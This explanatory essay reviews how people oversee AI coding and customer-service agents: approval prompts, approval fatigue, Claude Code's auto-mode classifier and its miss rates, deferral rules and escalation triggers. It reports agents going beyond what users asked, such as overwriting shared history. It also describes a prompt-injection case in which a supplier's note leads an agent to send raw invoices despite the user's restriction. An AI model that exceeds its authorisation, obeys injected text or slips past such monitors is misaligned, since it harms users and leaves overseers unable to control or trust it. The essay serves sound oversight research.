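An approval gate is a short fixed sequence that most people who use coding agents have encountered. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for the user's approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this required a lot of clicking, and users accepted 93% of the requests.

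How much protection a gate gives depends on what the approver sees and how often she has to answer.

### How the gate works

*Human-in-the-Loop Approvals* (Holloran, 2026) explains the mechanics using OpenAI's toolkit for building agents. A developer marks a tool, such as one that cancels orders, as needing approval. When the model tries to cancel order 123, the software pauses the agent before the tool runs, saves the agent's state and sends the request to a person, who may answer seconds or hours later. If the person approves, the agent resumes from the saved state and the tool runs. If the person refuses, the agent receives the refusal, ideally with a short reason, and can try something else.

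Requiring approval before each action takes one line of code, but things can still go wrong between the approval and the action. The approver may not be authorized to issue a $5,000 refund, or may lose that authorization while the request is in a queue. If the server crashes at the wrong moment, it may replay the approval and pay the refund twice. Holloran proposes checking the approver's permissions again when the tool runs and tying each approval to a single tool call.

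A setting that appears to require the user's approval may also not always do so. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried out five commercial agents in May and June 2026. With a permission set to "Needs approval", the Claude chatbot sometimes let a model decide instead of the user, and it created an email draft without asking the user.

### What the approver needs to see

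A reviewer's answer is informative only if she would have answered differently about a different action. So a dangerous request has to look different from a safe one in a way she can notice in the time she has.

Approval prompts often show a command without showing what it will do. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of "make clean && make", a routine command that is supposed to delete temporary files and rebuild a program. What it deletes depends on a file in the project. In one project it removes the temporary files, and in another it removes the source code and its whole history. The prompt is identical in both, so reading it more carefully wouldn't help. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) traces 31 of 290 user reports to prompts that show a command but not its effect on the user's files. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human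 Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in real products still show a raw command on a single line.

The evidence an approver needs may also lie several steps back. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) imagine a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to her auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, but sending the file would give the auditor the raw invoices, which the user had ruled out.

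Hossain and colleagues conclude that the approval prompt should repeat the user's original restriction word for word and name the exact tool, file and recipient. It should also state what the action would do when combined with the earlier steps, and link that statement to records the user can open. The prompt should show any gaps in those records.

The records shown to the approver must come from a source other than the agent. An agent's own explanation ("I'm processing the customer's refund") comes from the same model whose action the approver is checking, and anyone who has hijacked the model also controls the explanation. Holloran proposes having ordinary code look up the order, so that a mistaken refund would appear as "Refund $940.00 of $94.00", an error most people would catch at a glance.

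### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest test of approval gates so far. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic also tested auto mode, an automated check that allows or blocks actions in the user's place, on the same commands.

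The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the automated check blocked 937 (89%). The check blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only 6 that the check allowed. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat.

That decline is consistent with approval fatigue. But the early figure is more striking, because about five in six testers approved a dangerous command before they had much time to tire. They may have already had a habit of approving prompts, not understood the command, or not cared. The decline is also a comparison between different people, since each tester saw only one dangerous command. If testers who approve quickly reach their fiftieth prompt more often than those who read carefully, some of the decline comes from a change in which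 testers remained.

By a rough calculation, a person's approval was weak evidence that a command was safe. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and people approve 97% of the harmless ones, which is about the overall approval rate in Claude Code. The testers approved 86.4% of the dangerous ones. Approval then lowers the chance that a command is dangerous only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,120.

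The study's design limits how far this result applies to real work. The testers worked in a test environment on code that wasn't theirs, so they would have lost nothing if a database had been deleted. They also knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which may have made them more careful or more eager to finish. It's hard to say which effect was larger. Anthropic, which sells the product, gives no false-alarm rate for either side in this experiment, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The check probably didn't score well just by blocking too much, since an earlier version blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff.

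Anthropic also has some evidence from real projects. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is consistent with the experiment but is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode, a model graded the harm, and nobody knows how the unflagged sessions compare.

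People have done much better than 13.6% in other experiments. In one by Hossain and colleagues, participants who saw an ordinary short prompt refused 45% of unsafe actions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports that people who approved every action blocked about 60% of those that went beyond the user's request. But these participants only had to judge requests, and they should have refused roughly half of them in the first study and 7 of 18 in the second. Anthropic's testers also had coding to do, and saw one bad request among many harmless ones. Developers use approval gates in conditions much closer to these, so the lower figure is probably a better estimate for them, even if the exact number differs.

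### Approval in ordinary use

By August 2026, Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts. This rate alone is little evidence of how carefully users reviewed the prompts, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% if one request in 100 deserved a refusal.

The ways users avoid the prompts are more telling. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic puts rules that allow every command at 5%, and rules that allow any script in a language such as Python, which are nearly as permissive in practice, at another 43%. About 62% of users had at some point either turned prompts off altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts off. Approval prompts give no protection once users have removed them, and this should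 count against the method as much as the missed commands do.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers, found that approving actions without a close look was not limited to careless developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one kind of action this way, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference small enough to be chance. Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved without a close look, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. Heavier users probably hear of more incidents and also click through more prompts, but the gap remained after an adjustment for how long and how often people used agents. These are self-reports, but they give little reason to expect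 a warning or a training video to help much.

People ration their attention when approving requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which used interviews and a survey, found that 47.7% of 107 practitioners believed they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. About three-quarters looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. One interviewee explained the skimming by saying that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the point of being faster. This strategy is sensible provided that dangerous requests look dangerous, but some, such as "make clean", do not.

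### Plans and single commands

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual requests, so the same people who routinely approve commands are evidently willing to reject a plan.

A plan is easier to judge because it is in ordinary language and concerns what the user wants, so a developer can readily see when the agent has misunderstood her. It also comes at a point when changing course takes almost no effort. Plans show the kind of mistake that developers most often act on. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 65% of developers had stepped in because an agent misunderstood the task or headed the wrong way, and 54% because it chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach, but only 34% over a risky or destructive command.

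But the two rejection rates don't show that people are better at catching danger in plans. Plans may deserve rejection more often, and users may reject a plan only because they prefer a different software library. Nobody in Anthropic's experiment hid a dangerous step in a plan. A fair test would show the same deletion to some people as a line in a plan and to others as a single command, then compare how many in each group notice it. Until someone runs that test, the 39% is good evidence that people read plans but weak evidence that reading them prevents harm. An agent can also depart from a plan after its user has approved it.

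A user who rejects a command may mean "don't run this" or "stop trying to do this at all". An agent that assumes the narrower meaning may try another way to get the same result. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting the user specify which she means.

### When a gate is worth having

Approval gates still have some use despite these problems. Anthropic, which has the most reason to move people off manual approval, still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. It had earlier reported that the check offered in place of manual approval missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. For someone who already reviews every action carefully, Anthropic called switching to the check "arguably a regression".

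Those misses suggest that users can contribute knowledge of what they meant to authorise. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For instance, a user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed change, and the agent was about to overwrite the project's shared history. Anyone but the user would have to guess whether the request covered that, so asking her at that moment is more useful than asking her about dozens of harmless commands.

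Developers seem to want approval gates in such places. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 65% wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, already asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences and refuses some high-risk ones outright. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can hand control back so that a person can change the details of an action before it runs, which gives them more say than only approving or rejecting it.

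Programmer and blogger Willison (2026) accepts that the automated check is better than constant confirmation, but points out that it still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He wants more independent evidence that it stops malicious instructions hidden in what an agent reads, and would prefer to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm. Holloran similarly says that if every tool seems to need a gate, the agent probably has more access than its job requires.

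### Asking less often

The obvious response to approval fatigue is to ask for approval only when a mistake would be serious. Holloran sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo it. Drafting an email needs no approval, emailing a customer needs it only in unusual cases such as a bulk mailing, and moving money or deleting records always needs it. Making more actions reversible reduces the need for approval, and *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) notes that designers can do this, for example by having the agent save drafts, do dry runs, or move files to a recycle bin.

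But prompting people less often doesn't necessarily improve their answers. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond the user's request, such as reading her bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group had to approve or reject every action. For a second group, a model let eight harmless actions through and referred the other ten to the participants. A third group set rules beforehand ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

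| How people gave permission | Average prompts | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Model screened the actions first | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Set rules beforehand | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The people with rules were interrupted less but had the worst protection. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions when prompted. Perhaps having set a rule made them feel they had already dealt with the risk. Cutting the number of prompts by 40% did not make people more careful in Yan's sessions, but these took about 11 minutes, too short for the fatigue that builds up over months, so fewer prompts may still help in the long run.

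The timing of checks also matters. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that weighs the time a check takes against the time lost if an error goes unnoticed. If an agent goes wrong at step 5 of 30 and the user looks only at the end, she may have to redo 25 steps. A check at step 10 would have saved most of that work. In a trial with 48 people, 81% preferred checks at the points the model selected to a single check at the end, and participants finished about 14% faster with them. The trial supports a few well-placed checks over a single one at the end, but it didn't compare them with approval of every step. The model also assumes that the user can redo the work, so it doesn't cover actions such as wire transfers, which need to be checked before they happen.

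### Giving the approver better evidence

Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers make 12 decisions each, half of them about unsafe actions, using one of four prompts.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The details, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
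| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from simply giving people the facts. Arranging the facts around the consequence seemed to help further, but with 20 people per prompt, that difference could be chance. The arrangement made no difference for violations that depended on a chain of several steps; people approved 7 of 30 of these with either display.

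Prompts with better evidence take about twice as long to read. Fifty of the short prompts would take around 14 minutes, and fifty of the best ones nearly 28, which few developers would tolerate. Designers therefore need to combine the two remedies, because informative prompts are practical only if the agent rarely shows them.

For shell commands, the best evidence is what the command does when it runs. Caper, built by Wu, Chen and colleagues, runs each command in a sealed copy of the project, records which files it changed and what it tried to contact, and keeps or undoes the result depending on the verdict. On tasks that hid the harm inside an ordinary-looking tool, harm occurred in 7.8% of cases with Caper and in at least 35.3% with the six existing systems tested. Caper blocked only 1% of harmless versions of the same tasks. The approver in these tests was a model, so it is still unknown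 whether people would use such a report equally well. They may not, since *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) presents three user studies in which people missed errors in displays that list and summarise an agent's steps. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster, but Hossain and colleagues note that it also made people more confident when they were wrong.

Employers can also change the conditions in which people approve actions. Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting the agent finish a logical unit of work before showing all the changes together, and having someone who doesn't benefit from the result approve them. They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the approver catches them, and giving anyone who misses them a break or a different task. Anthropic's experiment in effect gave each tester one planted error. A company that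 routinely planted errors would learn whether its approval process works, but it would also have a record of its employees' lapses, which Mitchell and colleagues warn managers could use to judge performance.

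## Automated checks that escalate to a person

An approval gate requires a person to review every action, and that person tends to stop reading after a while. Many designs instead have software check every case and pass only some to a person. Online platforms have moderated content this way for years. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gives the example of Facebook, where an algorithm filtered out obvious violations and human moderators screened the rest.

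The person's causal role in such a design varies from case to case. She is in the loop when the software escalates a case and waits for her answer. She may have no role in the other cases, because nobody shows them to her. The automated check therefore determines which cases involve her, and any case it misses proceeds without her.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Auto mode, which Anthropic offers in place of manual approval, sorts an agent's actions in three steps. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file or searching the code, and actions that the user's narrow rules allow go ahead. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because the user can review and undo them later through version control. Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project, goes to a classifier.

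The classifier has two stages. In the first, a model instructed to block when in doubt gives only a yes-or-no answer. Most actions pass and run immediately. If the first stage flags an action, the model reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step, and either confirms the block or lifts it. This reserves the slow, expensive reasoning for the few actions that look suspicious.

At both stages the classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations so that a persuasive but wrong justification can't sway the decision, and leaves out the results of earlier tool calls because they may contain hostile instructions. This also removes some useful information. For example, if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel a job with a particular number, the classifier has no way to check whether the agent looked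 the number up or guessed it.

A block doesn't necessarily involve a person. The agent receives a reason for the refusal and an instruction to find a safer way to do the task. It may find one by itself or ask the user for permission. After three consecutive blocks, or twenty in one session, Claude Code falls back to an ordinary manual approval gate, though by then something has probably gone wrong in the session. If no person is present, as in a scheduled job, the run ends instead.

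### How often the classifier is wrong

Anthropic tested the first stage alone and both stages together on the 10,000 staff actions and the 52 cases of overreach described earlier, and on 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data outside the company.

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses, 52 real actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses, artificial data leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% |

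The second stage re-examines only what the first stage flagged, so it can lift a block but can't add one. It can therefore reduce false alarms but can't reduce misses, and it adds a miss whenever it wrongly lifts a block. Anthropic had to find out how large each change was.

The size of the rise in misses is quite uncertain because it is based on only 52 actions. The 17% miss rate represents about nine of them, and its 95% interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The interval for the first stage alone is about 2% to 17%. The false-alarm rate is based on 10,000 calls, so it is accurate to within about a tenth of a percentage point.

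A larger sample wouldn't necessarily fix two other problems with these figures. Anthropic took the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The set therefore excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which a classifier may well miss more often. Anthropic also tuned the first stage on these same actions, so the 6.6% figure is probably better than it would be on new ones. The figures describe the early 2026 version of the classifier, which Anthropic has since strengthened.

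The miss rate also depends on the task. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks, which made the user's goal clear but not how far the agent should go. Auto mode let through 81% of the dangerous actions, partly because 36.8% of all actions that changed something never reached the classifier. Among those that did, the classifier missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues don't think this contradicts Anthropic's 17% miss rate, because they designed their tasks to be hard. But a company whose staff give vague instructions shouldn't expect a miss rate of 17%.

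### How much work reaches the reviewer

The number of cases that an automated check sends to a person depends on four quantities. Let *N* be the number of actions checked, *p* the share that are dangerous, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. Then:

flags = *N* × [*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*]

The first term in the brackets covers dangerous actions that the check catches, and the second covers harmless actions that it flags by mistake. The number of dangerous actions that get through is *N* × *p* × *m*.

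Suppose 10,000 actions reach the classifier, 20 of them are dangerous, and every flag goes to a person. Auto mode does not send every flag to a person, but under these assumptions Anthropic's error rates give the following results.

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions flagged | 18.7 | 16.6 |
| Harmless actions flagged | 848.3 | 39.9 |
| Total flags for the reviewer | about 867 | about 57 |
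| Share of flags that are real | 2% | 29% |
| Dangerous actions missed | 1.3 | 3.4 |

At 30 seconds per flag, the first stage alone would give the reviewer more than seven hours of work. Adding the second stage would cut that to less than half an hour, but would let through about three dangerous actions instead of one.

The shorter list may still stop more dangerous actions, because the table assumes that the reviewer recognises every dangerous action she sees. With the first stage alone, she has to find 19 of them among 848 harmless ones. The longer list stops more dangerous actions only if the share she catches is at least 89% of the share she would catch on the short list (16.6 divided by 18.7). Anthropic's 1,053 testers blocked far fewer dangerous commands as they saw more prompts, so a reviewer with 867 flags could easily fall below 89%.

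The figure of 20 is invented, and the result is sensitive to it. If only 2 actions in 10,000 were dangerous, the two stages together would still send about 42 flags, and 4% of them would be real. A check that seems precise in a test with many dangerous actions can therefore produce mostly false alarms in ordinary use.

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a system close to the first design that an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro built. A small model approved routine actions, about 90% of the total, and sent sensitive ones to a person on Slack. The engineer shelved the project when auto mode came out.

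Auto mode brings in a person after three blocks in a row or twenty in total, which happens much less often than either column of the table suggests, although the agent may ask the user sooner. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would occur about once in 16 million tries, and it would take around 5,000 harmless actions to reach twenty. In practice they probably cluster, because a blocked agent may try something similar next. The rule mainly brings in a person when an agent keeps getting blocked, so it doesn't catch a single dangerous action that the classifier misses.

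The number of actions a check blocks is a poor measure of whether it works. At the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions contained a block, which Vorwerck presents as evidence that the classifier is useful. It may be, but with a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, about 10% of sessions with 26 checked actions each would contain a block even if none of the actions were dangerous. Gusto would need to examine the blocked actions to find out.

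### When a case is worth handing over

Escalating after three blocks in a row is a rule of thumb. Researchers working on *learning to defer* try to derive the right handover point from the errors and costs involved.

Earlier methods let a model decline to answer when it was unsure, at a fixed penalty for each refusal. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, pointed out that someone still has to decide those cases, and that person makes mistakes too. In their example, a model detects melanoma but does badly on the kind without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at recognising that kind, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer than with a referral. Likewise, if a doctor's decisions are biased against some group of patients, a less biased model should pass fewer of that group's cases to the doctor.

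Mozannar and Sontag proved what the best rule is when all mistakes are equally bad: the model should hand over a case if the expert is at least as likely as the model to get it right. Their framework also allows for a cost of asking. In general form, the system hands over case *x* when

*L*model(*x*) > *L*person(*x*) + *c*

where the two *L* terms are the expected losses if the model or the person decides, and *c* is the cost of asking. Suppose a mistake costs 1 and asking costs 0.05. If the model is wrong on 12% of cases like this one and the doctor on 4%, the comparison is 0.12 against 0.09, and the doctor should get the case. If the doctor is wrong on 10% of them, it is 0.12 against 0.15, and the model should keep it.

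*Act or Escalate?* (2026) uses a simpler version for AI agents. The agent is trying to predict what its user wants, so the user is right by definition and her expected loss is zero. The agent should then escalate when its chance of being right is below 1 − (loss from asking ÷ loss from a wrong action). If a wrong action is 20 times as bad as asking, the threshold is 95%. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold is 99.9%, and few agents could justify acting without asking.

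The rule is hard to apply because it requires an estimate of how the person would do on this particular case. Mozannar and Sontag learn this from records of her past decisions and train the model at the same time, so that it can focus on cases she handles badly. This makes good use of limited training data, but it may leave the model weakest on the cases she handles best, which becomes a problem if she changes jobs.

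### Busy and tired reviewers

The cost of referring a case to a reviewer depends on how many cases are already waiting, because each added case can delay later ones. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces the fixed cost of referral with a marginal cost, which is the reviewer's time on the case plus the extra waiting the case is expected to cause later. The system hands over a case when the expected cost of the model's error exceeds this marginal cost.

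In their experiments, a wrong answer costs 1, a review costs 0.25, and each waiting case costs 0.03 per round. The reviewer has a 35% chance of finishing a case in any round. For the last case of a session, their formulas give these thresholds:

| Cases already waiting | Hand over if the model's chance of being right is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 69% |
| 4 | 35% |
| 7 | 9% |
| 8 (queue full) | never |

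An answer with a 50% chance of being right would thus go to a person at quiet times and straight to the user at busy times. That is the best policy for the staff available, given those costs. But it lowers the standard of checking for people who ask at busy times, without anyone having decided to do so. The model treats the number of reviewers as fixed, whereas a hospital that saw its threshold fall every afternoon could hire another reviewer.

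Limited review also makes it harder to learn how reliable the model is. Nobody checks the answers the system accepts, so only escalated cases provide evidence. After a few lucky results, the system may start accepting a whole class of answers and then never receive the evidence that would correct this. Saketos and colleagues address this by having the system assume the lowest accuracy still plausible given the reviews so far, so it escalates more at the beginning and less as reviews come in.

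*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that experts are always right and lets a person's accuracy depend on how many cases they have already handled. In one of the paper's curves, accuracy starts at 90%, rises to 100% as the person warms up, and eventually falls to 70%. If the model is right 80% of the time on some kind of case, the person should get those cases early in the day but not at the end of a long shift, a distinction that a fixed threshold would miss.

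Zhang and colleagues' system beat earlier methods on four sets of images. However, they simulated the tired reviewers, using curves based on psychological research, and left out any recovery during a session. A method that accounts for fatigue should do well in a test built around fatigue. The result supports tracking a reviewer's workload, but a hospital would still have to find out how quickly its own staff tire and whether a break would help more than a better threshold.

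### Tiered Agentic Oversight

*Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to imitate the way hospital staff escalate cases from nurses to doctors to specialists. One model reads a medical case and lists the roles needed to assess it, such as pharmacist or cardiologist. Another model assigns each role to one of three tiers: initial screening, specialist review or expert consultation. The roles are instructions to general-purpose models, so the model acting as a cardiologist may have no more medical training than the one acting as a nurse.

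Each agent gives a risk level from low to critical, a confidence score from 0 to 1, its reasoning, and a recommendation on whether to escalate. A case is referred to the tier above if any agent recommends escalation or if the tier jointly decides to escalate. The higher tier can accept the case or send it back with comments. The second tier accepted 85% of referrals from the first, and the third accepted 70% of referrals from the second. A final model then combines all the opinions. The system can also request a human clinician, so a person is one more level above several layers of software.

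Kim and colleagues report that their system outperformed other methods on four of five safety benchmarks. On a medical triage benchmark, it scored 62.0% with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, against 57.1% for the best alternatives. This score measures how often decisions match a specified ethical principle, such as fairness, so it isn't a measure of diagnostic accuracy.

Their tests of the tiers are more useful to a designer. Removing the first-tier agents reduced safety the most. Putting the strongest models in the first tier and weaker ones above them worked almost as well as using the strongest everywhere, while the reverse order did worse. Most organisations put their strongest staff at the top instead. The first tier probably matters most because a case it wrongly clears never reaches the tiers above, just as auto mode's second stage never examines an action that the first has passed.

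Six doctors took part in a study of 20 triage scenarios. The system got 8 right alone and 12 with doctors' feedback, which corrected four mistakes and introduced none. This is encouraging, but if feedback were equally likely to help or harm, four changes would all go the same way one time in eight. The doctors themselves averaged 51.8%. They agreed moderately well on whether a case had needed human oversight, but very little on whether the system's final recommendation was appropriate. People may find it easier to agree on whether someone should review a case than on what the reviewer should decide.

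Kim and colleagues were surprised to find that the system's confidence scores were higher when it requested a human than when it handled a case alone. Most scores above 0.9 were for cases it had rated as high or critical risk. They interpret this as a sophisticated ability to recognise when human judgement matters.

A simpler explanation is that the score measures confidence in the risk rating, and an agent that is 95% confident that a case is critical has a very good reason to call a doctor. The instructions also told the agents to escalate high-risk cases. In one example, a physician had prescribed the wrong drugs to a 21-year-old dialysis patient and wanted help writing an apology. The agents rated the risk high or critical at every tier. There was little doubt that the patient could die, so the case needed a person.

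### Confidence, risk and disagreement as triggers

Expected loss is the chance of a mistake multiplied by the harm it would do. A confidence trigger estimates only the chance, and a risk trigger estimates only the harm. A disagreement trigger also estimates the chance, but it compares several answers instead of using the model's confidence in its own answer.

Confidence is the easiest trigger to implement because a model can output it along with its answer, but the evidence for it in medicine is poor. *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (2026) reports that the agents' average stated confidence was 0.83 to 0.95 and hardly differed between right and wrong decisions. A rule based on confidence alone changed none of the decisions of the five models tested, while rules based on the state of the workflow helped. In *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against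 Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026), three models' confidence in their first diagnosis was about 4.1 to 4.2 out of 5 whether dermatologists found the case easy or hard. A clinic that referred only low-confidence cases would miss many that its own specialists would find hard.

*Just how sure are you?* (2026) describes a training method that let a confidence threshold catch more errors with less human review. The paper also shows why a hospital should retest the threshold on its own patients. Under an existing method, accuracy fell from 70% to 23% between datasets, while the spread of confidence scores barely changed.

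Measuring disagreement takes more computing. The content moderation system in *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) has five agents judge each item and compares their reasons as well as their verdicts, so 1,000 items require 5,000 model outputs. Asking one model repeatedly is simpler but doesn't always work. Saketos and colleagues had small models answer each question 20 times. Agreement among the answers helped indicate whether they were correct in mathematics, but it was nearly useless on medical exam questions, where the better model was right only 79% of the time even when all 20 answers matched. Larger models may do better. Different models can also make the same mistakes, as the five CT monitors did when they all agreed with the detector on nearly a quarter of its errors.

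Models may also disagree because the question is hard for everyone, including experts. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026) reports that split verdicts among three models mark the clinical cases on which expert judgement is least reproducible, and takes this as support for escalating them. Under the learning-to-defer rule, that conclusion doesn't quite follow, because handing a case to an expert may gain little if experts are unreliable on it. The patient might need a second opinion or another test. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) makes the related criticism that a disagreement trigger ignores whether settling the disagreement would change the prediction. Rules that took this into account consistently did better in its experiments.

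A risk trigger catches cases like the dialysis patient's, in which the models are confident and unanimous but a mistake would be terrible. It can be as simple as a fixed rule that requires no estimates. For example, an engineering manager at the healthcare company Garner Health set auto mode never to approve messages to other people on its own. But in an intensive care unit, where nearly every case is high-risk, a risk trigger would escalate almost everything and recreate the approval gate. For most systems, it seems sensible to use fixed rules for the few actions that could do serious harm and a tested measure of error for the rest.

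None of these measures guarantees that a person takes over in time. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service. When a chat went beyond what the AI agent could do, a human worker could usually make up for the agent's failure, although the chat took 40.8% longer than comparable chats handled by people from the start. Workers were much less effective when they took over only after the customer had become upset. Those who stepped in on their own initiative, before any automatic trigger, resolved problems well and partly reversed the customer's bad mood. They may have chosen easier chats, which would bias the comparison. But they could step in early only because they could see chats that the software hadn't escalated.

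## Supervision while the system runs

The Alibaba workers who stepped in before any automatic trigger were supervising the AI agent in the ordinary sense of the word. The agent was already talking to customers, and the workers decided for themselves when to intervene. Having a person "on the loop" in this way lets the agent work without waiting for her, but nothing alerts her when she needs to step in.

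### Spotting a rare failure

Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring using signal detection theory, which models how people decide from uncertain evidence whether something is there. The overseer notices cues, such as an odd output or a low confidence score, and intervenes when the combined evidence reaches her decision threshold. A better display or more training can raise her sensitivity, which is how well she can tell failures from normal operation. Moving the threshold only trades misses for false alarms, or the reverse.

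For example, suppose an overseer sees 10,000 outputs, 10 of which are failures, and some look more suspicious to her than others. On her scale of suspicion, normal outputs average 0 and failures average 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Her sensitivity, written *d*′, is the gap between the two averages in standard deviations, so here *d*′ = 2. If she intervenes whenever her suspicion exceeds a threshold *c*, she catches a share Φ(*d*′ − *c*) of the failures and wrongly interrupts a share 1 − Φ(*c*) of the normal outputs, where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *z*.

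| Threshold | Failures caught | Failures missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.4 | 1.6 | 1,585 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 227 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 8.4 | 13 |

None of these thresholds works well. At the lowest, she interrupts nearly 190 normal outputs for each failure she catches, and at the highest she misses most of the failures. This happens because failures are rare. If half of the outputs were failures, the same person with a threshold of 1 would catch 4,207 of them and raise only 793 false alarms. Doubling her sensitivity to 4 would let her catch 8.4 of the 10 rare failures with only 13 false alarms. Telling her to be more careful would mostly lower her threshold rather than increase her sensitivity.

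The best threshold depends on what each mistake costs. If *p* is the share of outputs that are failures, total expected cost is lowest at

*c* = *d*′/2 + (1/*d*′) × ln[((1 − *p*)/*p*) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)]

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is about 1, and the 1,585 interruptions are worth it. If a miss is only 20 times as bad, the threshold is about 3, and she is right to let most failures through. An employer can therefore change what an overseer catches without changing the software. Gaube and colleagues mention productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly, which make every false alarm worse for the person who raises it.

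Even with a well-chosen threshold, oversight can fail if any of Gaube and colleagues' five conditions is not met. Monitoring requires that information be available, noticed and correctly interpreted, and intervention requires an overseer who is able to act and an action that is feasible. The cues may be scattered across several systems, for example, or the overseer may be unable to coordinate with a colleague who shares the job. The numerical example also holds the overseer's sensitivity constant throughout the day and the year, but research on automation gives good reason to doubt that it stays constant.

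### Bainbridge and the out-of-the-loop problem

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses industrial plant operators, with some examples from aircraft. Designers who consider operators unreliable automate as much as possible, then leave operators the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. These tasks are usually watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

An operator who only monitors a system no longer gets the practice she needs to take over. An experienced operator adjusts a process smoothly with few actions, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. Bainbridge argues that an expert who has only monitored for a long time may have become a novice again. She also takes over when something has already gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual.

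An operator who has to take over a plant in an emergency has lost track of what it is doing. Operators who controlled a plant by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. In an emergency, the operator must act before she has had time to do this.

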